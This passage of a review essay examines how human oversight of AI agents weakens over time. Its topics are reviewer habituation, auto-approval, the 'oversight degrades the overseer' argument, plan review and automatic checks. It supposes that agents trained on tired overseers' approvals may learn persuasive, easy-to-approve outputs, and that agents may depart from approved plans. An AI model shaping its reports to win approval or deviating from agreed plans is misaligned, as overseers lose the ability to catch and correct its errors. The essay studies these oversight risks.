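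*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for a similar change among people who review code written by agents. Reviewers' approval rate rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 points for Devin, but changed little for two other agents. People who reviewed several agents' code tended to become more approving of most of them, which is consistent with a change in the reviewers, according to the paper. But the agents could also have been improving, in which case reviewers would be right to approve more.

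People can also change how they supervise in ways that approval rates don't show. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than other users, but interrupt the agent more often too. Some of them may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble instead. Repeated approvals can also come from habit, fatigue or deadline pressure, so Salerno and colleagues warn that systems that learn what a user wants shouldn't treat them as a stable preference.

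### Whether better support can keep people in the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse with use: "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs attention, knowledge of the current situation and skill in the task. As an agent takes over more work, she practises the task less, follows it less closely and gets used to approving routine requests. She is then least prepared for the rare failure that requires her to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

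They add that if developers train agents on approvals from tired overseers, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to accept. These outputs would then make the overseers more careless.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility but have not shown that it occurs. Much of their evidence on declining skills comes from people using AI for tasks such as writing essays, rather than overseeing agents. Evidence on lasting skill loss is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Mitchell and colleagues' account of divided attention is better supported, since the developers in both interview studies described skimming or skipping information they knew might matter.

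Defenders of better tools can reply that operators fail because current systems ask them too many uninformative questions, and that better summaries, fewer interruptions and review of whole plans could restore their understanding. There is some evidence for each remedy. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers understood more and approved fewer unsafe requests when they had the relevant history. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so they seem to think harder about plans.

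But a user who rejects a plan has not necessarily found a fault in it. She may have changed her mind about what she wants, or the agent may have misunderstood a vague request. Approving a good plan also does not help if the agent departs from it, and the developers who treated plans as a record of the work would be the least likely to notice. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers, in which the choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

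Interrupting an operator less often can protect her attention without improving her understanding. If an automatic check blocks most of an agent's dangerous actions, a loan officer's files are safer, even though she knows no more about what the agent is doing. She may never see the dangerous actions that the check allows. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that the check lacks the information to decide, with a note of what is missing. This would use her time better than sending her hundreds of routine requests, but it would not reveal mistakes in the cases that the check decides without her.

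Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, but reply that tools still depend on abilities that heavy use of AI may weaken, and that no display can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer who does not know the subject. They want organisations to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether overseers catch them, and keeping reviewers separate from people who benefit when the work is approved. The loan officer would not meet that last requirement, because she has her own files to finish.

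The experiments on displays cannot settle this disagreement because they were too short to show what happens over months of use. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes, Hossain and colleagues' reviewers took about 20 minutes, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first two studies lasted an hour per person. The groups were also small, with 20 reviewers for each approval display and eight people in the whole AgentGUI study.
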